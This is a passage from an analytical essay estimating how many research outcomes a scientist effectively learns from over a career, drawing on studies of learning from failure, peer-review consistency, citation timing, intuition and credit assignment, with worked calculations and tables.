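The best-known study of learning from failure, Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), examined space launches and found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. After a year, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success. If those rates held every year, after three years they would still have 70 per cent of what they had learned from a failure and 4 per cent of what they had learned from a success.

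University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) illustrates this with two space shuttle launches that gave much the same warning. A piece of insulation broke off Atlantis during a launch and damaged a rocket booster, but the mission succeeded and there was little investigation. When insulation broke off Columbia during a launch a few months later, the shuttle was lost with its crew of seven, and a major inquiry recommended 29 changes.

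The launch study seems to contradict the surgery study, in which people got worse after their own failures. Both could be right, because an organisation includes the colleagues who learn from a failure as well as the person who failed. But the method may also explain part of the launch result. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* argues that the standard analysis, which predicts the next result from running totals of past successes and failures, can show learning where there is none.

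Suppose failures happen purely at random. Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays fixed while the number of past successes rises. Each failure therefore comes when the number of successes is at its highest for that run, so successes appear to cause failure. To fit the data as a whole, the analysis then has to make past failures appear to prevent further failures.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tried the standard method on American liver transplants and on random data built to resemble them. The apparent benefit of past failures was about twice as large in the random data as in the real transplants. A better test measured whether a death within a day of one transplant changed the risk for the next patient at the same centre. If anything, the next patient was more likely to die. Deaths further back made no clear difference, so the test gave no direct evidence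 that centres learned from failure. It would miss lessons that took more than ten operations to have an effect.

The critique weakens the claim that failures teach more than successes, but it doesn't refute the launch study, which may have avoided some of the problem through its other adjustments. The same bias can't explain the surgeons' own results, because they go in the opposite direction, but differences in patients' risk might. A surgeon who takes on sicker patients for several years will have more deaths both before and after any given operation, even if she learns from every one. KC and colleagues found no link between a surgeon's past failures and her patients' measured risk, but they accept that risks they couldn't measure may have changed over time.

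### What weights should we use for research?

In all of these studies, people repeat much the same task and soon find out whether it worked. A scientist rarely runs the same project twice, and she may disagree with her colleagues about whether it succeeded. The studies also measure how well people carry out a task, whereas research taste is about choosing which task to do. For a surgeon, the nearest equivalent would be deciding which patients to operate on.

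The surgery and racing studies also differ on how much people learn from others' successes, which are most of what a scientist reads about. If researchers learned as surgeons do, they would learn almost nothing from published successes. Research is probably more like motor racing, because many attempts fail, which makes a success more informative. But a racing driver can talk to the teammate who won, while a scientist usually has only the paper.

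Distance seems to matter too. Surgeons did not detectably learn from operations at other hospitals. We don't know how much they heard about those operations, but the result suggests that a project in the next room should get a much higher weight than one in a journal. The chip makers, however, learned easily from firms in other countries, perhaps because the firms were all making very similar products.

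For a project that a scientist supervises closely, a weight of 0.3 to 0.6 is consistent with all three sets of estimates. For an article, we can at least rule out extreme values such as 0.1. A machine-learning researcher who spends eight months on each project puts about 1,400 hours into it. Even a weight of 0.01 means that half an hour of reading teaches her as much as 14 hours of her own research, which is believable because a paper condenses months of work. With a weight of 0.1, a year of reading would teach her more than five years of projects would, and few supervisors would believe that of a student who had only read.

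The table gives the ranges that seem reasonable. They are judgements, informed only loosely by the studies.

| Kind of outcome | Learning weight |
|---|---|
| Project of one's own | 1 |
| Project supervised closely | 0.3–0.6 |
| Colleague's project, followed at lab meetings | 0.1–0.3 |
| Manuscript refereed | 0.02–0.1 |
| Unpublished failure heard about in conversation | 0.02–0.1 |
| Article read | 0.01–0.05 |

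A manuscript that a scientist referees counts for more than an article she reads, because she spends hours looking for faults in it and may see the other referees' reports. A story about a failure can be very short, but it is often about an attempt she could not have read about.

### Can a mentor teach faster than experience?

People who think about research taste disagree about how much one can learn second-hand. Some hold that scientists usually learn more by doing research than by reading or talking about it, because a description carries far less information than the experience. The laser builders who couldn't make a working laser from written sources are good evidence for this.

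Others point out that people learn slowly from experience and that a good mentor can teach them much faster. They compare a mentor's answers to supervised learning, in which a machine-learning system gets the correct answer to every example. Doing research alone is more like reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and then receives a score. A student whose project fails after eight months gets one score for dozens of decisions and has to work out which were bad. A mentor who hears her plan can tell her the same afternoon that her question is fine but her second experiment will be inconclusive whatever the result.

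These views are compatible if the first is about learning per outcome and the second is about learning per hour. Suppose a student asks her mentor to score twenty ideas, as Olah recommends, and each verdict has a weight of 0.05. The verdicts share the mentor's blind spots, so if their correlation is 0.3, they count as only three independent verdicts. Together they are worth 0.15 of a project, or about what she would learn from five weeks of her own research.

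But she can't keep learning at that rate. Another twenty verdicts of the same kind from the same mentor would raise the total only from about 3.0 to 3.1. She would learn much more by taking the ideas to someone who disagrees with him, or by asking him about a different kind of decision, such as when to abandon a project.

A mentor's verdict is also a prediction, not a research outcome. It is useful because he has seen many outcomes and can pass on what he learned from them without describing each one. If he learned the wrong lesson, he will pass that on too. The expert panels that Wen and colleagues tested picked the better of two methods no more often than chance, so on some questions a mentor's verdict may contain very little information. A student needs real results, her own or other people's, to find out which questions those are.

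### Predicting the result before reading it

A scientist can learn more from an article by predicting its results before she looks at them. She reads the question and the method, writes down what she expects and how confident she is, and then reads the results. Without a written prediction, she can easily persuade herself that she would have expected the result, and then she sees no reason to change her mind.

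Information theory gives a rough measure of how much a scientist can learn from a result. If she gave the result a probability of *p*, learning that it happened provides log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. A result she thought 90 per cent likely provides 0.15 bits, and one she thought 10 per cent likely provides 3.3. She can therefore learn the most when a confident prediction turns out to be wrong, but only if she notices the error and works out which of her beliefs led to it.

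How much she learns depends on what she tries to predict. Guessing whether the main hypothesis succeeded teaches her very little if 96 per cent of papers report success, as in the psychology sample described earlier, because the answer provides only about 0.24 bits on average, compared with 1 bit when both outcomes are equally likely. She would learn more by predicting which of five methods did best, how large the effect was, or which limitation the researchers would admit. Lab meetings are an even better place to practise, since more than half of the results that Fugelsang and colleagues recorded contradicted the scientists' predictions.

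The same technique works with a mentor. Before asking him which of two experiments to run, the student can predict his answer and his reasons. If he surprises her, she can repeat his argument in her own words and ask what she has missed. This shows her whether she has understood the argument or only remembered the answer. She will need the argument when she faces a decision they never discussed.

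Nobody seems to have measured how much more working scientists learn from a paper when they predict its results before reading them. Predicting also takes time, so a researcher who already struggles to keep up with her reading could probably do it for only a small share of her 80 articles.

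## How soon do results come back, and what can be learned from them?

Feedback delay is the time between a research decision and the evidence on whether it was good. A scientist may learn within a day whether she correctly predicted an experiment's result, but may wait a decade to learn whether a problem was worth three years of work. The table gives rough delays for four kinds of decision, based partly on the machine-learning student and the cell biologist described earlier.

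| Decision | Evidence on whether it was good | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| How to fix a bug or read a graph | The next run works or doesn't | Minutes to hours |
| How to design an experiment | The result is clear or inconclusive | A day to a few weeks |
| Which method to build a project on | The method works or fails | Months to three years |
| Which problem to work on | Other scientists use the answer or ignore it | Several years to decades |

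Because of the delay, a scientist has to keep choosing problems before she knows how her earlier choices turned out. Suppose the machine-learning student spends eight months on a project and then waits three years to see whether anyone uses the result. By then she will have started five more. If she chose the first for a bad reason, she may have chosen all six for the same reason.

A scientist can shorten the wait for results by choosing projects she can test in parts, so that she learns within weeks whether the central idea holds up. This is sensible for a beginner, but it mostly gives her practice at choosing quick projects, and some of what she learns may not apply to problems that take five years.

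### How reliable is the first verdict?

The first outside verdict on a project usually comes from referees, a few months after the work is finished. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, examined how much that verdict depends on who gives it. As programme chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they had sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43.

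Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted, and about 18 per cent of those the other rejected. Acceptance is some evidence of a good project, since committees choosing at random would have agreed on fewer than a quarter of the accepted papers. But one decision shouldn't change a scientist's opinion of a project much. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with nearly the same result. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), 50.6 per cent of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

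Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Referees' scores had almost no correlation with later citations among 414 accepted papers (0.05), but rejected papers with higher scores tended to receive more citations. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Some of the difference may come from selection, because accepted papers mostly had high scores and a correlation is harder to see within a narrow range. Even so, a student would learn little about long-term value by comparing the scores of her accepted papers.

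### How long does recognition take?

Citations are an imperfect measure of whether a problem was worth choosing. However, databases record when each one appeared, so we can see how long a scientist would have to wait for them. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, built a model of how citations accumulate. It assumes that papers with many citations are more visible and so receive more, that interest fades as a paper's ideas become familiar, and that papers differ in "fitness", which stands for how strongly other scientists respond to them. The number of citations a paper has after time *t* is then

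*c*(*t*) = *m*(e^(*λ*Φ(*x*)) − 1), where *x* = (ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*.

Here *λ* is the paper's relative fitness, *μ* sets how soon citations arrive, *σ* sets how slowly they fade, and *m* is a constant set at 30. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages.

They define a paper's impact time as e^*μ*, when Φ reaches one half. It was about three years for papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For papers in the biology journal *Cell*, it rose from 2.4 to 4 years over about a decade. The formula implies that at its impact time, a paper has received this share of all the citations it will ever get:

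(e^(*λ*/2) − 1) / (e^*λ* − 1) = 1 / (e^(*λ*/2) + 1).

The share is 38 per cent for a paper with a *λ* of 1, which ends up with about 50 citations, and 18 per cent for a paper with a *λ* of 3, which ends up with about 570. In this model, early citations therefore understate the most influential papers the most.

Using five years of data, the model predicted a range that included the actual citations 25 years later for 93.5 per cent of physics papers from the 1960s. But *Predicting long-term publication impact* (2019) recounts a 2014 objection by Wang, Mei and Hicks that early citations alone predicted long-term citations better than the model did.

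In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) followed 4,669 physics papers for 50 years and grouped them by the shape of their citation histories. In one group of 374 papers, about 60 per cent ended up among the most-cited tenth of the sample. On average, papers in this group received only 7 per cent of their citations in the first two years, and their counts at that point were similar to those of other papers. Even with ten years of data, the model's forecasts for this group were wrong by about 40 per cent on average.

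Recognition sometimes takes much longer. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for late recognition. They scored each paper by the total amount its yearly citations fell below a straight line drawn from its count in the year of publication to its count in its best year, giving more weight to years with few citations. The scores showed no gap between ordinary papers and extreme cases, so late recognition is a matter of degree. In the fifteen most extreme cases, citations took off between 46 and 101 years after publication. The longest wait was for a 1901 paper by Karl Pearson on principal component analysis, now a standard statistical method.

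Most papers have a single early peak, and Ke and colleagues estimate that nearly 90 per cent have already dropped sharply from it. So if few people have used an ordinary project's result after five years or so, a scientist can fairly conclude that few ever will. She is most likely to be wrong about exceptional projects, the ones that people with good research taste are supposed to recognise.

Early evidence can favour the wrong choice. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and highly novel if it was in the top 1 per cent of its field on this measure. In a summary on the economics website VoxEU, they report that highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most-cited 1 per cent when citations were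 counted for less than three years. From the fourth year on, highly novel papers were more likely to be in that group, and over 14 years their odds were 40 per cent higher.

A scientist who judged her choices after two years would therefore learn to avoid unusual combinations, but if she waited ten years she would learn to look for them. She would also need to look outside her own field, because the extra citations came from other disciplines.

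### When can people trust their intuition?

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when professionals can rely on their intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition fails, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders who used it well. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only if the situation offers cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and if people have enough opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

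A nurse who cares for newborns can meet both conditions, since infections produce early signs and she soon finds out which babies were ill. A stock picker meets neither, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it.

Choosing research problems partly meets the first condition. A chemist can often tell that a reaction will be too slow, and a statistician can see that a study has too few participants. These cues don't guarantee success, but Kahneman and Klein accept that skill can develop even where luck matters, as in poker. It is much less clear which cues separate a good problem from a great one.

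Choosing problems mostly fails the second condition. Chess masters learn an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over a decade of serious play, and every game ends with an undisputed result. A scientist may finish fewer than a hundred projects in three decades, wait years for evidence on each, and still disagree with her colleagues about what it means. She can also learn from other people's projects, but those results are just as slow and open to dispute.

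Designing experiments meets both conditions much better. A senior scientist may therefore have excellent intuition about experiments and poor intuition about problems. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Their example is auditors, who may be good at checking what customers owe a firm but bad at spotting fraud. The scientist may not notice the difference in herself, because a mistaken intuition can feel as convincing as a correct one.

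Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Something similar could happen in research if a department head thinks a topic has no future and gives it no money or students. The topic will probably go nowhere, and she will count that as a correct prediction.

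When the cues are weak, simple statistical formulas often do better than professionals. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better in 63, professionals did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Formulas do better largely because they apply weak cues consistently. This gives some support to the data-volume argument, since an AI might use weak signs of a good problem more consistently than people do. But a formula also needs a reliable measure of success, many similar cases and fairly stable conditions, and research problems mostly lack all three.

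### Which decision caused the result?

Credit assignment means working out which decision, person or accident caused an outcome. The term comes from AI, where *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. A system that learns by trial and error may take hundreds of actions before it receives a reward, and it then has to identify which of them led to it. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), most methods give more credit to recent actions. This works badly when the decisive action came early and many irrelevant ones followed.

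People may well make the same mistake. A student whose project fails after eight months may blame last week's experiment, which she remembers vividly, even though the cause was the question she chose in the first week.

A made-up example shows how little one failure reveals about an idea. Suppose half of a scientist's ideas are good, she carries out 70 per cent of her projects well, and 80 per cent escape bad luck, such as a collaborator leaving or a rival publishing first. If these are independent and a project needs all three to succeed, 28 per cent of her projects succeed. When one fails, the chance that its idea was good is

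0.5 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.28) ≈ 31 per cent.

Before she started, she would have put the chance that her idea was right at 50 per cent, so the failure has taught her a little. If she can show that she did the work well, the chance falls to 17 per cent. If she finds a mistake that would have ruined the project whether or not the idea was right, the chance returns to 50 per cent, because the failure is then no evidence against the idea.

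Success can be just as hard to interpret. If 1,000 scientists each choose five problems at random, and each problem has a 30 per cent chance of working out, about two of the scientists will succeed on all five. Other people, and perhaps the two scientists themselves, may conclude that they are very good at choosing problems.

### Telling 30 per cent from 40 per cent

Suppose one kind of project succeeds 30 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. A scientist who always chose the second kind would succeed a third more often than one who always chose the first. How many projects would a scientist need to finish to discover this difference from her own record?

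Researchers planning a study usually adopt the 5 per cent threshold for significance and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the power). *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives a formula for comparing two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with average *p̄*. At those standards, the number needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

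With rates of 0.3 and 0.4, this becomes

*n* = (1.322 + 0.565)² / 0.01 ≈ 356.

She would need about 356 projects of each kind, or 712 altogether. At three a year, that would take 237 years. The total is more than four times our highest estimate of the direct outcomes in a long career.

She would need even more projects if she sometimes misjudged how they turned out. If she misclassified a fifth of successes and a fifth of failures, the success rates would appear to be 38 and 44 per cent, and she would need about 1,050 projects of each kind.

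Larger differences are much easier to find. She would need about 42 projects of each kind to tell a 30 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one, and about 20 of each to tell 10 per cent from 50 per cent. A scientist can therefore learn from her own experience that one kind of project is hopeless, but she will struggle to learn which of two reasonable kinds is slightly better.

The usual standards are also stricter than she needs. She has to choose some project next, so any evidence that improves her odds is useful, even if it falls well short of proof. Suppose she finishes 20 projects of each kind and then favours whichever has succeeded more often. She has about a 69 per cent chance of favouring the better kind and a 20 per cent chance of favouring the worse one, with a tie the rest of the time.

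### What can a post-mortem recover?

The calculation treats each project as a single pass or fail, but a project can teach a scientist much more than that. An explanation of why a project failed can partly substitute for a large sample of outcomes. Suppose she finds that her instrument was too noisy to detect the effect. She can estimate the noise before starting the next project, and she doesn't need hundreds of failures to know that it matters.

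*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations try to learn from rare events. One is to experience each event more richly. For a scientist, this could mean studying the dozens of decisions in a project as well as its final result. The other is to simulate events that haven't happened. In Klein's premortem, for example, the team imagines before starting that the project has failed disastrously, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why.

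In a post-mortem, a scientist tries to work out why a finished project succeeded or failed. She can often find the step that went wrong and tell whether a cheaper test could have revealed the problem months earlier. If she wrote down her predictions, she can also see which ones were wrong. Otherwise she has to rely on memory, which Dunbar found unreliable in the scientists he studied.

But she can't find out what would have happened if she had chosen a different problem. She usually can't tell whether the same project would have succeeded on a second attempt, or whether its result will matter in ten years. Several explanations may fit the same failure, and a team may settle on one because everybody can accept it. March and colleagues warn that the methods they describe don't guarantee valid knowledge. A post-mortem is most reliable when it suggests something the team can test, such as repeating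 the failed measurement with a better instrument.

### Lessons that go out of date

A correct lesson can become wrong when a field changes. A machine-learning researcher who learned ten years ago that a method needed too much computing power might still reject it today, even though faster computers have made it practical. Wang and colleagues mention superconductivity papers that received a burst of new citations after physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. Someone who had dismissed the older work could have been right for years until that discovery.

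Suppose a scientist finishes three projects a year for 31 years, or 93 in all, and each lesson loses half its value every five years. At the end of her career, the lessons from all 93 projects are worth about as much as those from 23 recent ones. If lessons take 15 years to lose half their value, the figure is about 51. The real rate is unknown and must vary between fields. Lessons probably lose value faster in machine learning than in classical mechanics.

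Slow feedback makes the loss worse. If a scientist waits four years to find out whether she chose a good problem, and lessons lose half their value every five years, the lesson has lost 43 per cent of its value by the time she learns it. Lessons about running experiments arrive sooner and often last longer, because a biologist still has to check her controls after her field has moved on to other problems.

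## What does one career add up to?

Scientists publish about 1.3 papers a year, according to Huang and colleagues, so someone who does research for 30 years writes about 40. If she also reads 20 articles a month, that adds up to 7,200 readings. Those readings are worth 72 projects of her own with a learning weight of 0.01, and 720 with a weight of 0.1. Reading could therefore count for between about 2 and 18 times as much as her 40 papers, depending on a weight that nobody has measured. The reading rate matters less, since reading 23 articles a month instead of 20 would raise the lower figure only from 72 to 83.

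### Adding up the sources

The table below gives a better estimate for the same scientist by allowing for repeated readings and abandoned projects, and by including what she learns from other people. The numbers of outcomes come from the earlier sections, with guesses where nobody has counted. Every learning weight is an assumption, including the weight of 1 for all her own projects, even those she only contributed to.

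Forty papers represent about 30 distinct projects. In the middle case she leads 15 of these, abandons another 15 and contributes to 10 that other people lead, which makes 40 direct outcomes. Scientists who last this long average more than 40 papers, but a few very prolific people raise that average.

For articles, the middle value uses the median of 10 readings a month and counts only first readings. The high value does the same with the mean of 20, and the low value counts only new articles that the median researcher reads in full with great care. Colleagues' projects are those she hears about at lab meetings during nine years of training. We count only about half of the projects her students work on, because the rest are already among her own. We leave out seminars because most of what speakers present also appears in articles.

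The low and middle values for refereeing use the journal averages. The high value uses a rule from *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) that an author should write three reviews for each submission. If she submits each of her 40 papers twice before a journal accepts it, she owes 240 reviews, covering about 190 different manuscripts. If she submits each paper only once, she owes 120 reviews, covering about 94 manuscripts, which is close to the middle value.

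| Source | Number of outcomes (low / middle / high) | Assumed weight (low / middle / high) | Effective outcomes before discount (low / middle / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own projects | 24 / 40 / 70 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 24 / 40 / 70 |
| Students' projects | 0 / 12 / 40 | 0.3 / 0.45 / 0.6 | 0 / 5 / 24 |
| Colleagues' projects | 36 / 48 / 72 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 4 / 10 / 22 |
| Manuscripts refereed | 63 / 111 / 190 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.1 | 1 / 6 / 19 |
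| Failures heard about in conversation | 120 / 360 / 1,080 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.1 | 2 / 18 / 108 |
| New articles read | 870 / 2,400 / 4,800 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.05 | 9 / 48 / 240 |
| **Total** | | | **40 / 127 / 483** |

In the middle case, a scientist learns about twice as much from other people's work as from her own. The low total of 40 and the high total of 483 assume that every input is low or high at once, which is unlikely, so the plausible range is probably narrower.

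The total of 3,000 outcomes we supposed earlier, which included reading, refereeing and conversation, now looks far too high. For a scientist to reach it with the other middle values unchanged, each article she reads would need a weight of about 1.2, so half an hour of reading would have to teach her more than a whole project of her own.

### The discount for repetition

These totals treat every outcome as new, but many repeat each other. We can't apply the discount formula to all 2,400 articles at once, because with a correlation of 0.3 they would count as only about three, as if she had read about a single approach for 30 years. Suppose instead that articles come in groups of 20 on one approach and all other outcomes come in groups of four. Outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, and different groups are independent. We then divide the effective outcomes from articles by 6.7,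 as in the earlier example of 20 papers, and those from every other source by

1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9.

The middle total falls from 127 to 49, and the low and high totals fall to 18 and 164. Reading falls the most, from 48 effective outcomes to 7, while her own projects fall from 40 to 21. If the correlation is only 0.1, the middle total is 77. The true discount might be larger, because this calculation leaves out overlap between sources, such as an article about a result she has already heard about from a colleague.

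The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest at their middle values.

| Input changed | Total before discount | Total after discount |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an article, from 0.01 to 0.05 | 103–199 | 45–59 |
| New articles read, from 870 to 4,800 | 96–175 | 44–56 |
| Failures heard about, from 120 to 1,080 | 115–163 | 42–67 |
| Own projects, from 24 to 70 | 111–157 | 40–64 |
| Manuscripts refereed, from 63 to 190 | 124–131 | 47–51 |

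The weight given to each article affects the estimate most until the discount for repetition is applied. After that, the number of projects a scientist runs herself and the number of failures she hears about matter more, because the twentieth article on one approach adds so little. A better survey of how much scientists read would therefore barely improve the estimate. It would help more to know how many projects they abandon, how often they hear about other people's failures, and how much the outcomes repeat each other.

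### A biologist and a machine-learning researcher

The same calculation gives different answers in different fields. Our example compares a cell biologist and a machine-learning researcher who each train for nine years and then head a group for 20 years. We assume that each chose and steered half of her group's projects, and we count those as her own work and the rest as her students'.

The biologist finishes three projects during her training and abandons three. Her group, like the British ones described earlier, takes on about 87 projects in 20 years. The machine-learning researcher finishes 13 projects in training and abandons 13. She then supervises eight doctoral students, who each finish seven projects and abandon seven.

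The machine-learning figures are harder to check against publications because estimates of publication rates differ so much. Huang and colleagues found that computer scientists published about 1.2 papers a year and only about five in a career, but their main database covers conferences poorly. In *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) used a database of leading computer-science conferences and found that AI professors now publish more than 4.5 papers a year each, counting a professor who works in several areas as a fraction of a person in each. At that rate, 20 years would produce 90 papers, or about 68 distinct projects, somewhat more than the 56 that our researcher's students finish. But the rate has doubled within a decade, so few professors can have sustained it for 20 years.

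Refereeing loads also vary. *Strengthening Subcommunities* (2022) reports that referees for the 2021 NeurIPS conference received six or seven papers each, and that AAAI, another large AI conference, asked some referees to review as many as ten. *Insights from serving as one of TheWebConference 2025 Program Chairs* gives an average of 3.3 papers per referee. Someone who referees for one conference like NeurIPS and one like The Web Conference each year sees about ten papers a year, or 300 in 30 years.

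The table uses the same middle weights as before.

| Source | Biologist: number | Biologist: effective | Machine learning: number | Machine learning: effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own projects | 50 | 50 | 82 | 82 |
| Students' projects | 43 | 19 | 56 | 25 |
| Colleagues' projects | 48 | 10 | 216 | 43 |
| Manuscripts refereed | 111 | 6 | 300 | 15 |
| Failures heard about | 360 | 18 | 360 | 18 |
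| New articles read | 2,400 | 48 | 2,400 | 48 |
| **Total before discount** | | **151** | | **231** |
| **Total after discount** | | **61** | | **104** |

After the discount, the low and high totals are 27 and 168 for the biologist, and 51 and 261 for the machine-learning researcher. Both middle totals are higher than the first scientist's 49 because these two lead productive groups. The machine-learning researcher learns from more outcomes mainly because projects in her field take months instead of years.

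However, her lessons probably go out of date sooner. *You can't skip exploration* compares research taste to capital that loses value, very quickly in fields like AI. Chen and colleagues note that AI conference papers are often outdated by the time researchers present them. According to *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025), on average, 17 per cent of the top 20 research keywords at a major AI conference change each year. If lessons expired at that rate, half would be gone in less than four years. Lessons probably last longer than that, since they can still be useful after their topic drops out of the top 20.

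By the earlier calculation, the lessons of a long career keep about a quarter of their value at its end if that value halves every five years, and a little over half if it halves every fifteen. If the five-year rate applies to machine learning and the fifteen-year rate to cell biology, the machine-learning researcher ends her career with the equivalent of 25 current outcomes and the biologist with 33. These rates are guesses, but they show that working in a faster field does not necessarily leave a scientist with more useful experience.

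### Choosing problems and designing experiments

All the totals so far count projects, so they apply mainly to problem choice. They are probably a little high even for that, because an adviser may have chosen the scientist's problems during her training, and at any time she does not yet know whether her latest choices were good.

For experiment design, we need to count experiments. At the rates estimated earlier, the biologist runs 144 distinct experiments in training and the machine-learning researcher runs 810. Each also hears about the experiments of eight colleagues during those years and then about those of her own group. That adds about 2,750 for the biologist and 9,840 for the machine-learning researcher. If each of these teaches a fifth as much as an experiment of one's own, the totals are

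144 + 0.2 × 2,750 ≈ 700, and 810 + 0.2 × 9,840 ≈ 2,800.

We leave out experiments in articles and refereed manuscripts, because authors seldom describe the ones that they designed badly.

Experiments within a project also repeat each other. The biologist runs 48 per project and the machine-learning researcher runs 60. If experiments in the same project have a correlation of 0.1, we divide the totals by 5.7 and 6.9.

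| | Biologist | Machine-learning researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Problem choice, before discount | 151 | 231 |
| Problem choice, after discount | 61 | 104 |
| Experiment design, before discount | 700 | 2,800 |
| Experiment design, after discount | 120 | 400 |

The top two rows are measured in projects of one's own and the bottom two in single experiments, so we can't add them together. We used a lower correlation for experiments because each one involves some new design decisions. If the correlation were 0.3, as for projects, the totals for experiment design would fall to about 46 and 150. The biologist would then have fewer effective outcomes for designing experiments than for choosing problems, although she would still get them much sooner.

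Scientists' own tallies suggest that experiment counts vary even more than this. Several school pupils have asked researchers on the British website I'm a Scientist how many experiments they have done. The answers in *How many things have you tested* (Macartney, Collins and Emery, 2021) range from a little over 200 experiments in total to about 400 chemical reactions a year. The second figure is more than eight times our biologist's 48 experiments a year, counting repeats.

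The replies also show why we need to discount for repetition. Jokl (2016), in *how many experiments have you done*, put his total in the hundreds but said many were repeats or very similar to each other. Shearer (2022), in *How many times have you done an experiment in physics*, was still a doctoral student when she estimated her total at between the high hundreds and more than 1,000. Her total included tests on over 500 laser devices during a research placement, which probably taught her much less about design than 500 different experiments would have.

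### Has anyone else estimated a total?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many research outcomes a scientist effectively learns from in a career. *You can't skip exploration* predicts that AI systems could make far more observations than even the longest-lived human expert, but gives no number for either.

Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* gives the closest published figure, a "few pieces of feedback" a year from testing one's own ideas. Three a year would be 90 in 30 years. Our middle estimate for the 40-paper scientist is 40 outcomes from her own projects, 127 with other people's work added, and 49 after the discount. The fairest comparison is with the 40, since Olah's figure also covers only one's own work, and 40 is less than half of 90. But Olah works in machine learning, and our machine-learning researcher has 82 direct outcomes, which is close to 90.

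In another answer on I'm a Scientist, a group leader estimated that 50 to 60 people had worked in the group over ten years, each on at least one project, and had carried out about 100 studies. That is nearly two studies per person, close to the low end of our assumed two to four projects, which include abandoned ones. But this group completed its studies in ten years, while we assumed that the biologist's group would take on 87 projects in 20 years.

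## Does judgement improve as a scientist sees more outcomes?

If scientists learn judgement from outcomes, those who have seen more outcomes should judge better. Researchers have tested this by tracking scientists' citations over their careers, asking junior and senior academics to forecast the results of the same experiments, and following the quality of referees' reports over time. They have mostly found little or no benefit from experience, although none of these tests measures research taste directly.

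### When do scientists publish their best work?

Wang and Barabási point out that John Fenn was 67 when he began the research that won him a Nobel Prize in chemistry. He is a counterexample to Einstein's joke that anyone who hasn't made a great contribution to science by 30 never will.

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had been publishing for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between.

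Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. To see why, the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers and kept the publication dates fixed. The shuffled careers had the same age pattern, so the number of papers the physicists published each year was enough to explain it. The most successful physicists also received more citations per paper as their careers went on, but the same rise appeared in the shuffled careers, so it isn't evidence that their judgement improved.

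To estimate how large an improvement this test would reveal, suppose a physicist writes 50 papers, and the later 25 tend to get 50 per cent more citations than the first 25. Given how much citations vary from paper to paper, her most-cited paper would fall in the later half nearly three-quarters of the time. With a 10 per cent improvement, that drops to about 56 per cent. A large average improvement therefore seems unlikely, but the test could easily miss a small one.

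Sinatra and colleagues then asked whether scientists differ in anything except luck and the number of papers they write. A model with only those two ingredients failed, because physicists who had written equally many papers differed too much in how often others cited them. They added a factor for each scientist, *Q*:

*c* = *Q* × *p*,

where *c* is a paper's citations after ten years and *p* is the potential of the project, which the model draws at random from the same distribution for everyone. To estimate *Q*, they averaged the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, so that one famous paper would not dominate:

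*Q* = e^(average of ln *c* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average of ln *p* over all papers. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had *Q* values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so we can compare the two parts. The variance of ln *Q* was 0.21 and that of ln *p* was 0.93. Differences between scientists therefore account for about

0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93) ≈ 18 per cent

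of the variation in citations on this scale, and the model puts the rest down to luck.

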